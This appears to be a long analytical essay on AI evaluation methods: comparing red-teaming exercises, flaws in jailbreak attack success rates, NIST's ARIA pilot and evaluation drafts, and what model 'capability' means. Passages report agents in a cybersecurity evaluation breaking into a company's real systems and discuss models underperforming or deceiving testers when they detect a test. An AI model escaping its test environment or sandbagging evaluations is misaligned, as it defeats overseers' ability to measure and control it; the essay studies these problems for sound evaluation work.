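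The bound applies only to the average failure rate in the kind of use that the tester sampled. The average matters little to an attacker, who can keep using any request that works. The calculation doesn't apply to 300 attempts that a red team chose for itself. If they were all variations on one idea, they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If the team was very skilled, its 300 failed attempts may be more reassuring than 300 random conversations, but the formula can't express that as a percentage. The bound also stops applying when use changes, so a bound calculated from conversations with English-speaking office workers wouldn't cover a chatbot's use in a Lisbon primary school.

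### Six early exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises and found that they had little in common beyond the name. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the public contest at DEF CON. Developers have since replaced these models, but the comparison is a useful record of the range of exercises people called red-teaming.

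The purposes of red-teaming ranged from investigating national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour of any sort. Some early work on Bing Chat looked more like open-ended exploration of what the model could do. Some organisations ran a single round of tests, while others used each round to choose what to examine next.

The teams consisted of handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models. Crowd members had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A count of these testers' successes therefore partly reflects how they chose to use their limited time.

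Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developers' fixes had worked.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They relied on public accounts and accepted that companies might do more in private. They also found that in all six cases they examined, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence therefore counts against treating red-teaming as proof of safety, but it hardly shows that the exercises were useless. *Security practices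 in AI development* (2025) links the criticism to a wider pattern of companies acknowledging a danger and announcing that they are already dealing with it.

A survey of 104 research papers found that 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that the survey treated as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. Two testers who define hate speech differently can read the same answer and disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

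### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined what it takes to compare two attack success rates, focusing on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Their opening example is a medical study that follows patients on a new drug for two years and patients on the old drug for three. A higher survival rate on the new drug would not show that it was better, however many patients took part. For a sound comparison, the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate.

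Their main example of a mismatch is a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The new method had 392 attempts at each harmful request, and the researchers judged the most promising answer. The rival method had one answer per request. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The new method may still be better, but the gap in success rates is not good evidence that it is.

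Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with different model settings. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied much more. Under some settings, more of the requests had a small chance of succeeding on each attempt, and 49 attempts were often enough for such a request to succeed at least once. The two imaginary chatbots described earlier differed in the same way.

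Even when two studies calculate success rates the same way, their requests may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues assembled 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models in the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allowed. Answering a permitted question is not a safety failure, so a high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

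The judge is another source of error. In many studies, a second language model or a simple program decides whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be:

(share of real successes that the judge recognises) × α + (share of failed attacks that it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

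Changing the judge can even reverse how models rank. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

These examples show that well-known comparisons can fail, but not how often published comparisons do. To estimate that, somebody would have to check a representative sample of studies.

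### NIST's ARIA pilot

The draft *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) assigned some of these questions to separate tests in NIST's pilot. Model testing would check whether an application did what its developer claimed. Red teamers would find out how many violations they could produce and when the safeguards failed. Field testing would show how often people came across helpful or harmful information in ordinary use. The plan also stated that ARIA was "not a comparative model test".

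Five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot, according to its final report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The red-teaming was a contest held in September and October 2024 and open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and that participants tried to produce as many violations as possible. The number of violations they found is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objects to exercises that aim to collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible, and recommends that teams also examine how an organisation develops a system and where people will use it.

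*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scores for three of the applications. It uses questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and expert judgements of 196 sessions. The final report counts 508 judged dialogues, probably because it covers all seven applications. Higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns that comparing applications is not meaningful because each had a different task, so this table should be read down each column.

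| Score | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, overall | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, overall | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, overall | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Model testing, broken guardrails only | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red-teaming, broken guardrails only | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Field testing, broken guardrails only | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

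The travel planner got its highest overall score in red-teaming, the television guide in field testing, and the meal planner in model testing. A developer who ran only one kind of test would have missed the worst result for two of the three applications. On broken guardrails alone, red-teaming produced higher scores than field testing in every case, as one would expect when testers are trying to break them.

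The meal planner's high score in model testing is harder to explain. NIST's script for it had only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues caution that the score rests on small samples and suggest several reasons for it. Users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the application may have handled single scripted questions badly, or the script may have been a poor imitation of real meal planning. The pilot's data cannot show which explanation is right.

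Users and experts also disagreed about the television guide. Field testers' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers gave a risk score of 0, but experts scored broken guardrails in field testing at 3.26. Part of the gap may come from wrongful refusals, which NIST also counts as broken guardrails and which a user who has received no spoilers may not notice.

The report's totals also show that the rate of broken guardrails depends on the denominator. Across all the tests, experts made 964 judgements about risk. They recorded a broken guardrail in 185 and none in 445. In the rest, they either could not decide or did not reach that question. Broken guardrails therefore make up 19% of all the judgements, or 29% of those with a definite answer. Neither figure is an attack success rate, because the total includes ordinary use and some dialogues received more than one judgement.

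The pilot's design is more valuable than its findings about the applications. Field testing is the part of the pilot best suited to estimating frequency, but 19 people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been a random sample of users and none had encountered a particular fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of users affected would be about 15%. Greenberg and colleagues declined to rank the models because NIST had not yet worked out how to show uncertainty in the scores.

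*Reality Check* (2025) proposes using red-teaming and field testing together, to see whether weaknesses that adversaries find also appear in regular use. This seems the best way to combine them. A red team could discover that a meal planner sometimes ignores a nut allergy, and a large field test could then estimate how often this happens to users with nut allergies.

### Would common reporting rules be enough?

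Researchers may not need to agree on what red-teaming is to compare their results, as long as they report the same details. Feffer and colleagues recommend that every report give at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, the fixes that followed and any other evaluations of the system. Their longer list of questions includes what access the testers had and whether somebody else could reproduce the exercise.

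Such rules could largely solve the counting problem. If two laboratories publish the number of attempts and successes for every request, a reader can calculate success per attempt for both, and usually comparable figures for repeated attempts too. This works whether the laboratories call their work red-teaming or automated evaluation. It would be a considerable improvement, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and that their code often omits the calculation. Without very detailed records, researchers often cannot correct a bad comparison afterwards.

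Common rules help less with judging success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even identical test procedures can give misleading results if the judge makes different errors on different systems. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system, but nobody can calculate that accuracy without first deciding which answers are violations. Two laboratories that disagree about the seven borderline political requests could therefore report everything they did and still have no common success rate. They would need to agree on what counts as a violation, though not on a definition of red-teaming.

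Human searches are even harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results can change considerably with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools, and that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. Experts with six months and volunteers with half an hour each could fill in the same form. If the volunteers reported more successes, that would not show that their model was less safe, since they may have chosen easier targets. The form would be more useful if it also listed the areas the team knowingly left untested, as Feffer and colleagues suggest, because readers could then see which areas a clean result does not cover.

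## Evaluation as a set of tasks, an activity and a judgement

Feffer and colleagues want every red-teaming report to list any other evaluations of the system. Two developers could answer that very differently, because official texts use "evaluation" for a set of tasks, the activity of testing, and a judgement of whether a system is good enough. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages at night and tell them whether to come to the emergency department. The developer might list a file of 1,000 medical questions, which alone gives no information about the chatbot, or the week its engineers spent putting those questions to the chatbot. The hospital might use "evaluation" for its conclusion that the chatbot was safe enough to use.

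### A set of tasks

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". According to a footnote, the guide uses this definition for simplicity, while others often call such a set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the overall testing activity.

This usage is practical because people can share a set of tasks, number its versions and criticise it before anybody runs it. For example, a doctor could read the 1,000 questions and notice that none of them concerns children, and so find a fault in the evaluation without using the chatbot.

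The guide does not keep to its definition. It advises that evaluations "should be done for a well-defined reason", which makes sense for an activity but not for a set of tasks. It also lists human uplift studies among the evaluations outside its scope. An uplift study measures whether people perform a task better with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. The people receive the tasks, so the study does not fit the guide's definition. NIST also uses the word in the broader way. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for what NIST used to call AI.

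A more serious limitation for the hospital is that the guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow all of its advice on choosing tasks, running them and scoring the answers, and still not know what the score means.

The guide also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. A program can check whether the chatbot chose answer C, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a frightened patient would understand the advice, so evaluators may leave that question out. The guide gives no examples of this happening.

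### An activity

An older NIST text, the draft glossary in *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), defines an evaluation more broadly, as a "formally defined, fully contained set of experiments" together with its documentation, data, metrics, results and analysis. The 1,000 questions would be one component of such an evaluation. NIST added that the glossary's definitions applied only to that document.

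NIST's current draft, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, describes three stages: evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, and then analyse and report the results. NIST's announcement of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents automated benchmark evaluation as one of several types of evaluation.

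The international network based its guide partly on NIST's draft, and the two documents differ mostly in terminology. An engineer could follow either one and do nearly the same work. The difference matters at the end of the process, because NIST's draft treats analysis and reporting as part of the work.

NIST asked readers of its draft AI 800-2 which other terms it should add to the glossary or encourage the whole field to standardise. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, the glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to perform equally well when circumstances change. NIST adapted that definition from an ISO/IEC vocabulary on trustworthiness.

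Comments closed on 31 March 2026. In July, the network's guide still linked to the initial public draft. The final version may appear under another number, since NIST has begun to renumber at least some of its AI reports. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems was numbered AI 100-2, but the November 2026 draft, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-102.

NIST also runs evaluations itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. A genomics laboratory could submit its own dataset and learn how leading models perform on it. NIST would provide the measurements, but the laboratory would still have to decide whether any of the models was good enough for its work.

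### Why an average score is not enough

The Princeton researchers mainly criticized AI 800-2 for concentrating on what models can do and giving too little attention to how reliably they do it. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers called these findings preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks.

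Reliability matters to the hospital even when two chatbots are equally accurate. Suppose a steady chatbot and an erratic one both answer 90% of the questions correctly. The steady one always gets the same 90% right, while the erratic one has a 90% chance of getting any question right each time. If the hospital asked each question five times, as the Princeton researchers did with their tasks, the steady chatbot would answer 90% of the questions correctly all five times, but the erratic one would do so for only 0.9^5, or about 59%. The hospital could stop the steady chatbot from answering questions on the topics it gets wrong, but this wouldn't work for the erratic one because it could get any question wrong.

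An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Telling a patient with chest pain to wait until morning would count the same as giving the wrong opening hours for the pharmacy. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* therefore asks NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. It also suggests that claims about a system specify whether a person will check its work, because 90% accuracy may be acceptable with that check but too low without it. A nurse who reads every draft reply can catch many of the chatbot's mistakes.

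Faults in a set of tasks can also distort conclusions about reliability. In a customer-service benchmark, the researchers found wrong answer keys that made some AI agents look overconfident, because an agent that was sure of a correct answer lost credit for it. When they used a version without the known errors, almost all of the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

The comment makes a good case for repeated runs, which an evaluator can add to most benchmarks at some extra cost. Severity is harder to automate. The researchers had a language model check transcripts against a set of rules and rate each violation, but someone had to decide on the rules first.

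The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, also responded to the draft in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST said at the start that it did not plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders may have to compare the draft with a final version to work out which suggestions NIST accepted.

### A judgement

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), gives the clearest official account of evaluation as a judgement. It describes evaluation as determining "if or to what extent an evaluation target meets or exceeds" certain characteristics or criteria. In this sense, a score of 92% on the medical questions is not an evaluation, but it could support one if the hospital had already decided what score it needed and why.

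In the outline, testing is only one way to evaluate a system, alongside others such as interviewing users. A test determines a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification determines whether a system meets its specifications, and validation determines whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST bases both definitions on ISO 9000, a vocabulary for quality management.

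The table applies these terms to the hospital's chatbot. The outline does not define "benchmark" or "audit", so those rows follow common usage.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The 1,000 medical questions, with approved answers and a scoring rule |
| Test | Engineers put the questions to the chatbot under a fixed procedure and count the approved answers |
| Verification | The developer checks that the chatbot gives the emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain, as the specification requires |
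| Validation | The hospital finds out whether the chatbot meets the needs of its own patients and night staff |
| Audit | An outsider examines records to see whether the hospital and developer followed the required procedures |
| Evaluation | The hospital determines whether the chatbot meets its criteria, using tests, interviews or other documented methods |

A chatbot can pass verification and fail validation if, for example, its specification requires clear answers in English but many of the patients who use it speak only Portuguese. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the user and the context, so a developer that sells the same chatbot to 50 hospitals can verify it once but cannot validate it for hospitals it knows nothing about. An audit could find that the records of a test are complete even if the test was badly chosen.

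NIST admits that evaluators cannot turn every objective into something testable. For example, a hospital could measure patients' satisfaction by counting complaints, which is easy to repeat but misses patients who were unhappy and said nothing. It could instead ask open questions, which would reveal more but make the results harder to compare. NIST says testing may never fully answer some heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour.

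"Validity" also has more than one meaning in NIST's texts. The glossary for NIST's 2025 pilot of chatbots and planners defines it as how well an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. In the TEVV outline, validity is a property of the testing method. Someone at a hospital who read "high validity" in a report could therefore mistake a rating of the chatbot's output for a rating of the test.

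The outline is still far from being a standard. In August 2026, NIST's project page still listed it as a draft outline. NIST plans to submit a full draft to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI, and ISO/IEC may then change it. The American College of Radiology (ACR) objected that the outline "does not reconcile with ISO 22989" and recommended a table to harmonise the two. It also pointed out that the outline does not properly cover drift, the gradual change in a system's performance or in the data it receives. Drift matters in medicine because a chatbot's advice may be good in spring but out of date by autumn if a drug has been recalled.

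A later NIST draft, AI 200-2, goes further towards judging a system by its effects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces the draft, which NIST released in August as a method for assessing a system's "real-world impact and outcomes". An organisation builds the assessment around its own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, names the final stage as "synthesize and interrogate", and argues that an organisation should ask whether it learned what it needed to know from the evaluation, rather than aim merely to show that its system has "passed TEVV". The hospital, for example, might need to know whether fewer patients with serious symptoms stayed at home.

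NIST had not settled its vocabulary by then. It sought comments until 6 October 2026, and the first item was how to define and use testing, evaluation, validation and verification. In March, NIST (2026) had called common terminology "nascent" in its report on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

### ISO/IEC and software testing

ISO/IEC 22989 places verification and validation before deployment in a system's life cycle, and continuous validation and re-evaluation in later stages. Re-evaluation can lead an organisation to revise the system's objectives and requirements as well as check its results. For instance, if the hospital began to use its chatbot for children, it would need to reconsider the chatbot's requirements before running more tests.

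A separate specification, TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), explains how the older software-testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 applies to AI. The final draft, on which committees voted between June and August 2025, treats the basic concepts of software testing as applicable to any AI system and adds specialist tests for AI models and data quality.

Testing in this tradition can include work that doesn't give a model any tasks. A tester might examine the chatbot's training data and find almost no cases involving children. That could be a data-quality test under TS 42119-2, but it would not be an evaluation under the international network's definition, because nobody has given the chatbot a task.

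Using established software-testing methods saves developers from inventing new procedures and forms, but not all of these methods transfer easily to AI. Engineers usually test complicated software by checking its parts separately and then checking how they work together. NIST notes that this is often difficult with AI systems, since a large model does not divide neatly into parts and its effects on the rest of the system are hard to predict. Many findings will also be probabilities, because a chatbot that calculates a dose correctly today may not do so tomorrow with the same input, as a conventional program should.

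### What the AI Act asks a provider to do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to perform model evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but Article 3 does not define "model evaluation". The duty concerns the underlying model and large-scale risks, so a hospital would not take it on merely by using a chatbot built on such a model.

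Suppose a provider gives its model 500 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens, and the model answers 80% correctly. Filing the score is enough if evaluation means running a recognised set of tasks. If it means reaching a defensible judgement, the provider must also explain what the score implies about the model's ability to help somebody cause an outbreak. That is much harder, and the score might imply very little.

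The structure of Article 55 gives some support to the narrower reading. Assessing and mitigating systemic risks is a separate duty, which suggests that evaluation supplies the evidence and the judgement comes afterwards. But the Act's purpose for evaluation is to identify and reduce those risks, and a provider that ran an irrelevant benchmark would hardly serve that purpose, even if it followed a standard protocol. The most reasonable reading is probably that an evaluation must produce evidence that could support a judgement but need not reach one.

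The Code of Practice fits that reading because it treats benchmarks, question-and-answer sets, human uplift studies and simulations as possible methods of evaluation, and has separate steps for estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. It also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so a provider that signs the Code has to defend its score, even if it leaves its judgement about the risk for a later step. Internal validity means roughly that a result is sound within the test. If the model found the answers to the 500 questions online, its score would not show what the provider claimed. External validity would be in doubt if the model recognised that it was in a test and behaved differently from usual.

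The definition also affects how much of the test environment a provider has to account for. According to an August report by METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI models, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into the real systems of the company Hugging Face. If an evaluation is an activity, it included the agents' internet access and the barriers meant to contain them, and a report that gave only the tasks and scores would be seriously incomplete. Under the narrower definition of an evaluation as a set of tasks, the break-in was a failure of the test environment and not part of the evaluation.

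The network's guide leans towards the wider view in its practical advice. It tells evaluators to isolate test environments carefully, turn off internet access unless it is essential, and record what models do. But it presents the first two measures mainly as ways to stop models from cheating, and it leaves evaluations of agents, where isolation matters most, to other documents. The environment should count as part of the evaluation because it affects the score as well as safety. If a model can reach outside systems, its score no longer reflects the test as designed.

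## What it means to say that a model has a capability

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", and evaluation guides tell testers to measure capabilities. The Act doesn't define "capability". Article 3(64) only sets the level at which capabilities count as high-impact, by comparison with the most advanced models. The NIST glossary and the general terms in ISO/IEC 22989 offer little help in defining the word.

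The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines "capability elicitation" but not "capability", and it describes capability evaluations as tests that aim to measure a model's capabilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which organises the existing terminology, describes these evaluations as focusing on "what AI systems can and cannot do". That is clearer, but people disagree about what "can" means here.

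Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. A tester gives the model 200 programs, each with one flaw, and counts how many flaws it finds. "Capability" might mean this count, or it might mean an underlying ability that the count is only evidence of.

### Performance on given tasks

Most simply, a capability is what a model does on a given kind of task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it more carefully as a model's "stable performance pattern" over groups of similar test items. A single failure doesn't count against the model, since it may result from a chance error, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers.

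A single success is weak evidence that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and produces random text. It could give any correct answer by luck, but few people would say it has the ability to answer. They conclude that a capability requires reliable success, though the required rate varies. For something harmful, such as producing hate speech, one success may be enough to cause concern.

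This performance account is easy to apply because it requires no theory of how the model works. But a high score can come from something other than the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed. A defender of the performance account could fairly say that the first tests covered too few kinds of item, but the researchers knew which items to add only because they already had an idea of what it means for one sentence to follow from others.

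A model can also score low on a test of a capability it has. Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. Similarly, a language model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that make mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it may make these mistakes because it doesn't see the individual letters, rather than because it can't count.

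### What the model would do if it tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They borrow the idea from a debate about human abilities but don't assume that models have intentions. In their sense, a model tries to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at addition.

Their full definition has two parts. The model must reliably succeed across many queries under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and settings, and only the queries on which it tries count. They think that people who build and test models usually work with the first part alone. To show why that isn't enough, they describe a user who tells a chatbot to answer 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The chatbot gives the right answer without doing the addition.

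To find out whether a model is trying, a tester can change the question in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the plus sign becomes the word "plus". The chatbot that always answers 57 fails the first check, so the tester discards its answer. The tester repeats this for every query, then calculates the success rate among the remaining attempts.

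Harding and Sharadin admit that the checks have limits. In translation, almost any change to the text matters, so a tester may have no irrelevant changes to make. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question to rule out a memorised answer. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

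### A trait inferred from scores

Psychologists infer abilities from patterns of answers, and some AI evaluators now do the same. On this account, a capability is a hidden trait that explains why a model does well on some questions and badly on others. The simplest statistical model of this kind is:

log-odds of a correct answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. An analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the answers of many models, and can use the estimates to predict how a model will do on a question that only other models have answered.

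The statistics don't identify the trait, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applied a standard method of this kind to benchmark scores and found a single dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the scores' shared variance. The study argues that such methods fail to separate a model's capabilities from its size. A statistical model that represented size separately fitted the data better. It also predicted performance outside the original data better than rival methods that used benchmark scores alone. Some correlation with size is unsurprising, since larger models may well be more capable, but a number that mostly reflects size is weak evidence of the ability to find security flaws in particular.

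### Refusals, tools and tests that a model detects

The table applies the three accounts to models whose scores are hard to interpret. None of the sources gives all these verdicts, so they are partly interpretation.

| Account | Model that refuses | Model that needs tools or fine-tuning | Model that underperforms because it detects the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on given tasks | Lacks the capability under the tested conditions | Has it only in the version that succeeded | Lacks it under test conditions |
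| Success if the model tries | Has it, if it reliably succeeds when it tries | Often has it with tools; fine-tuning makes a new model | Has it, if it succeeds under other conditions |
| Trait inferred from scores | Depends on how the analyst scores refusals | Each version gets its own estimate | Gets a low estimate unless its answers form an odd pattern |

Suppose the model refuses to examine 150 of the 200 programs and finds the flaw in 45 of the other 50. It scores 22.5% on all the programs but 90% on those it attempted. Harding and Sharadin would not count the refusals as attempts. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, mostly changes how often the model tries to do harmful things. It usually leaves the ability in place, since a little further training or a clever prompt can often bring the behaviour back.

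The 90% may still be too high, because the model might have refused the most complicated programs and might do much worse on those if it tried. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries. An analyst estimating a hidden trait, such as ability, faces a similar problem. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes the ability look low, but leaving them out works only if the reasons for refusing are unrelated to difficulty.

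A model that always refused would be a harder case for the conditional account. If no prompt could get the model to try to find flaws, it seems odd to say that it can find them, even if it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest that the account could also require the model to have some reasonable probability of producing the relevant output.

They also separate a general ability from an ability in a particular product. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, the model still has the ability but the product does not. This distinction is useful to the regulator. The 22.5% may be close to what people would get if they can reach the model only through a website that refuses, but the higher figure is more relevant if anybody can download the model and retrain it.

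When a model uses tools, it is less clear what the word "model" covers. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its central mathematical function and treat prompts and surrounding software as background conditions, but they accept that very elaborate software may create a new model. They regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. If the model finds flaws only when it can run the programs, it still seems reasonable to say that it can find flaws, much as a carpenter can build a table although she needs a saw. But if the tool is a scanner that lists the flaws and the model copies the list, the scanner has found the flaws. The model's answers would still pass the behavioural test for trying, because they would change with the flaw and stay the same when the tester reworded the request.

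The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by making the claim about a whole system. Carro and colleagues recommend describing the evaluated system and its operating conditions, including its version, settings, tools and computing budget. "This model finds 80% of the flaws with this scanner and ten minutes per program" is a claim that others can check, and it does not overstate what the model can do.

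Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, makes a new model. But if a small amount of fine-tuning is enough for the new model to show an ability, they count this as indirect evidence that the original already had it. They suggest that the computing power needed might indicate how difficult a capability is to bring out. It makes sense to treat this as a matter of degree, since ten examples may only teach the model how to lay out its answer, while a million could teach it computer security.

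A model that does worse because it detects a test is a more serious problem. The network's guide warns that a model's behaviour may change when cues in the input suggest an evaluation. It advises evaluators to report any case in which the model mentions being tested, but adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. How to measure this unspoken awareness is still an open research question.

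Repeating the test doesn't help if every version contains the same cue. The model will consistently score low, and under the performance account, that is evidence that it lacks the capability. A trait estimate will also be low. An analyst might notice something wrong if the model answered difficult questions and missed easy ones, but not if it did slightly worse on everything.

The conditional account at least makes sense of the statement that a model can do something but did not do it in the test. The behavioural check for whether the model tried may still give the wrong result. A model might detect arithmetic tests and add one to every correct sum. It would answer 58 when asked for 23 plus 34, and 59 when 23 becomes 24, however the question was worded. It would therefore pass both checks for trying to add, and a tester would record a failed attempt. Only a test without the cue that the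 model detects, or an examination of its internal workings, would reveal that it can add.

Claims that a model has a capability can also become impossible to disprove, because whenever the model fails, someone can suggest that it was not trying. Harding and Sharadin reduce this risk by requiring testers to decide in advance how they will judge whether a model is trying. But under their protocol, a model lacks a capability only if no set of background conditions produces reliable success, and nobody can search every prompt and setting. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore remains provisional, rather like a red team's report that it found no weaknesses.

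### Elicitation and performance optimisation

Evaluators usually deal with these problems by adjusting the test until the model does better. The network's guide calls this "capability elicitation" and notes that NIST's draft AI 800-2 calls it "performance optimisation". "Elicitation" suggests that the adjustments bring out an ability the model already has, whereas "optimisation" doesn't assume any hidden ability.

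The documents overlap in how they treat capability. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* says that NIST's draft focuses on using evaluations "to measure model capabilities", so NIST also expects scores to be evidence of something beyond themselves. The network's guide combines two ideas when it describes elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities" after training. If a prompt unlocks an ability, the model already had it, but if the prompt enhances an ability, the tester has changed what she meant to measure.

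The practical advice is mostly about avoiding inflated scores. Evaluators can adjust the instructions, the answer format and how much the model reasons, but they should do this on items that they don't use for the final score. The network's guide calls tuning and scoring on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting with two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 programs, the tester might explore with five, tune on 145 and report results for the remaining 50. If she also tuned on those 50, she could fit the prompt to their peculiarities and mistake the result for a general ability to find flaws.

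Evaluators also have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt. The network's guide recommends identical scoring but allows different prompts if the goal is to find out what each model can do. Harding and Sharadin go further and argue that a fair comparison should use the conditions that suit each model best. A common prompt may handicap one model more than another. However, if one developer spent months perfecting a prompt and another spent an afternoon, a comparison of their best scores would partly measure the developers' effort.

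The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice uses the term "model elicitation" in Appendix 3. It asks providers to reduce the risk that a test underestimates a model's capabilities, including because the model deceives its testers. It also requires providers to at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the way the providers expect others to use it.

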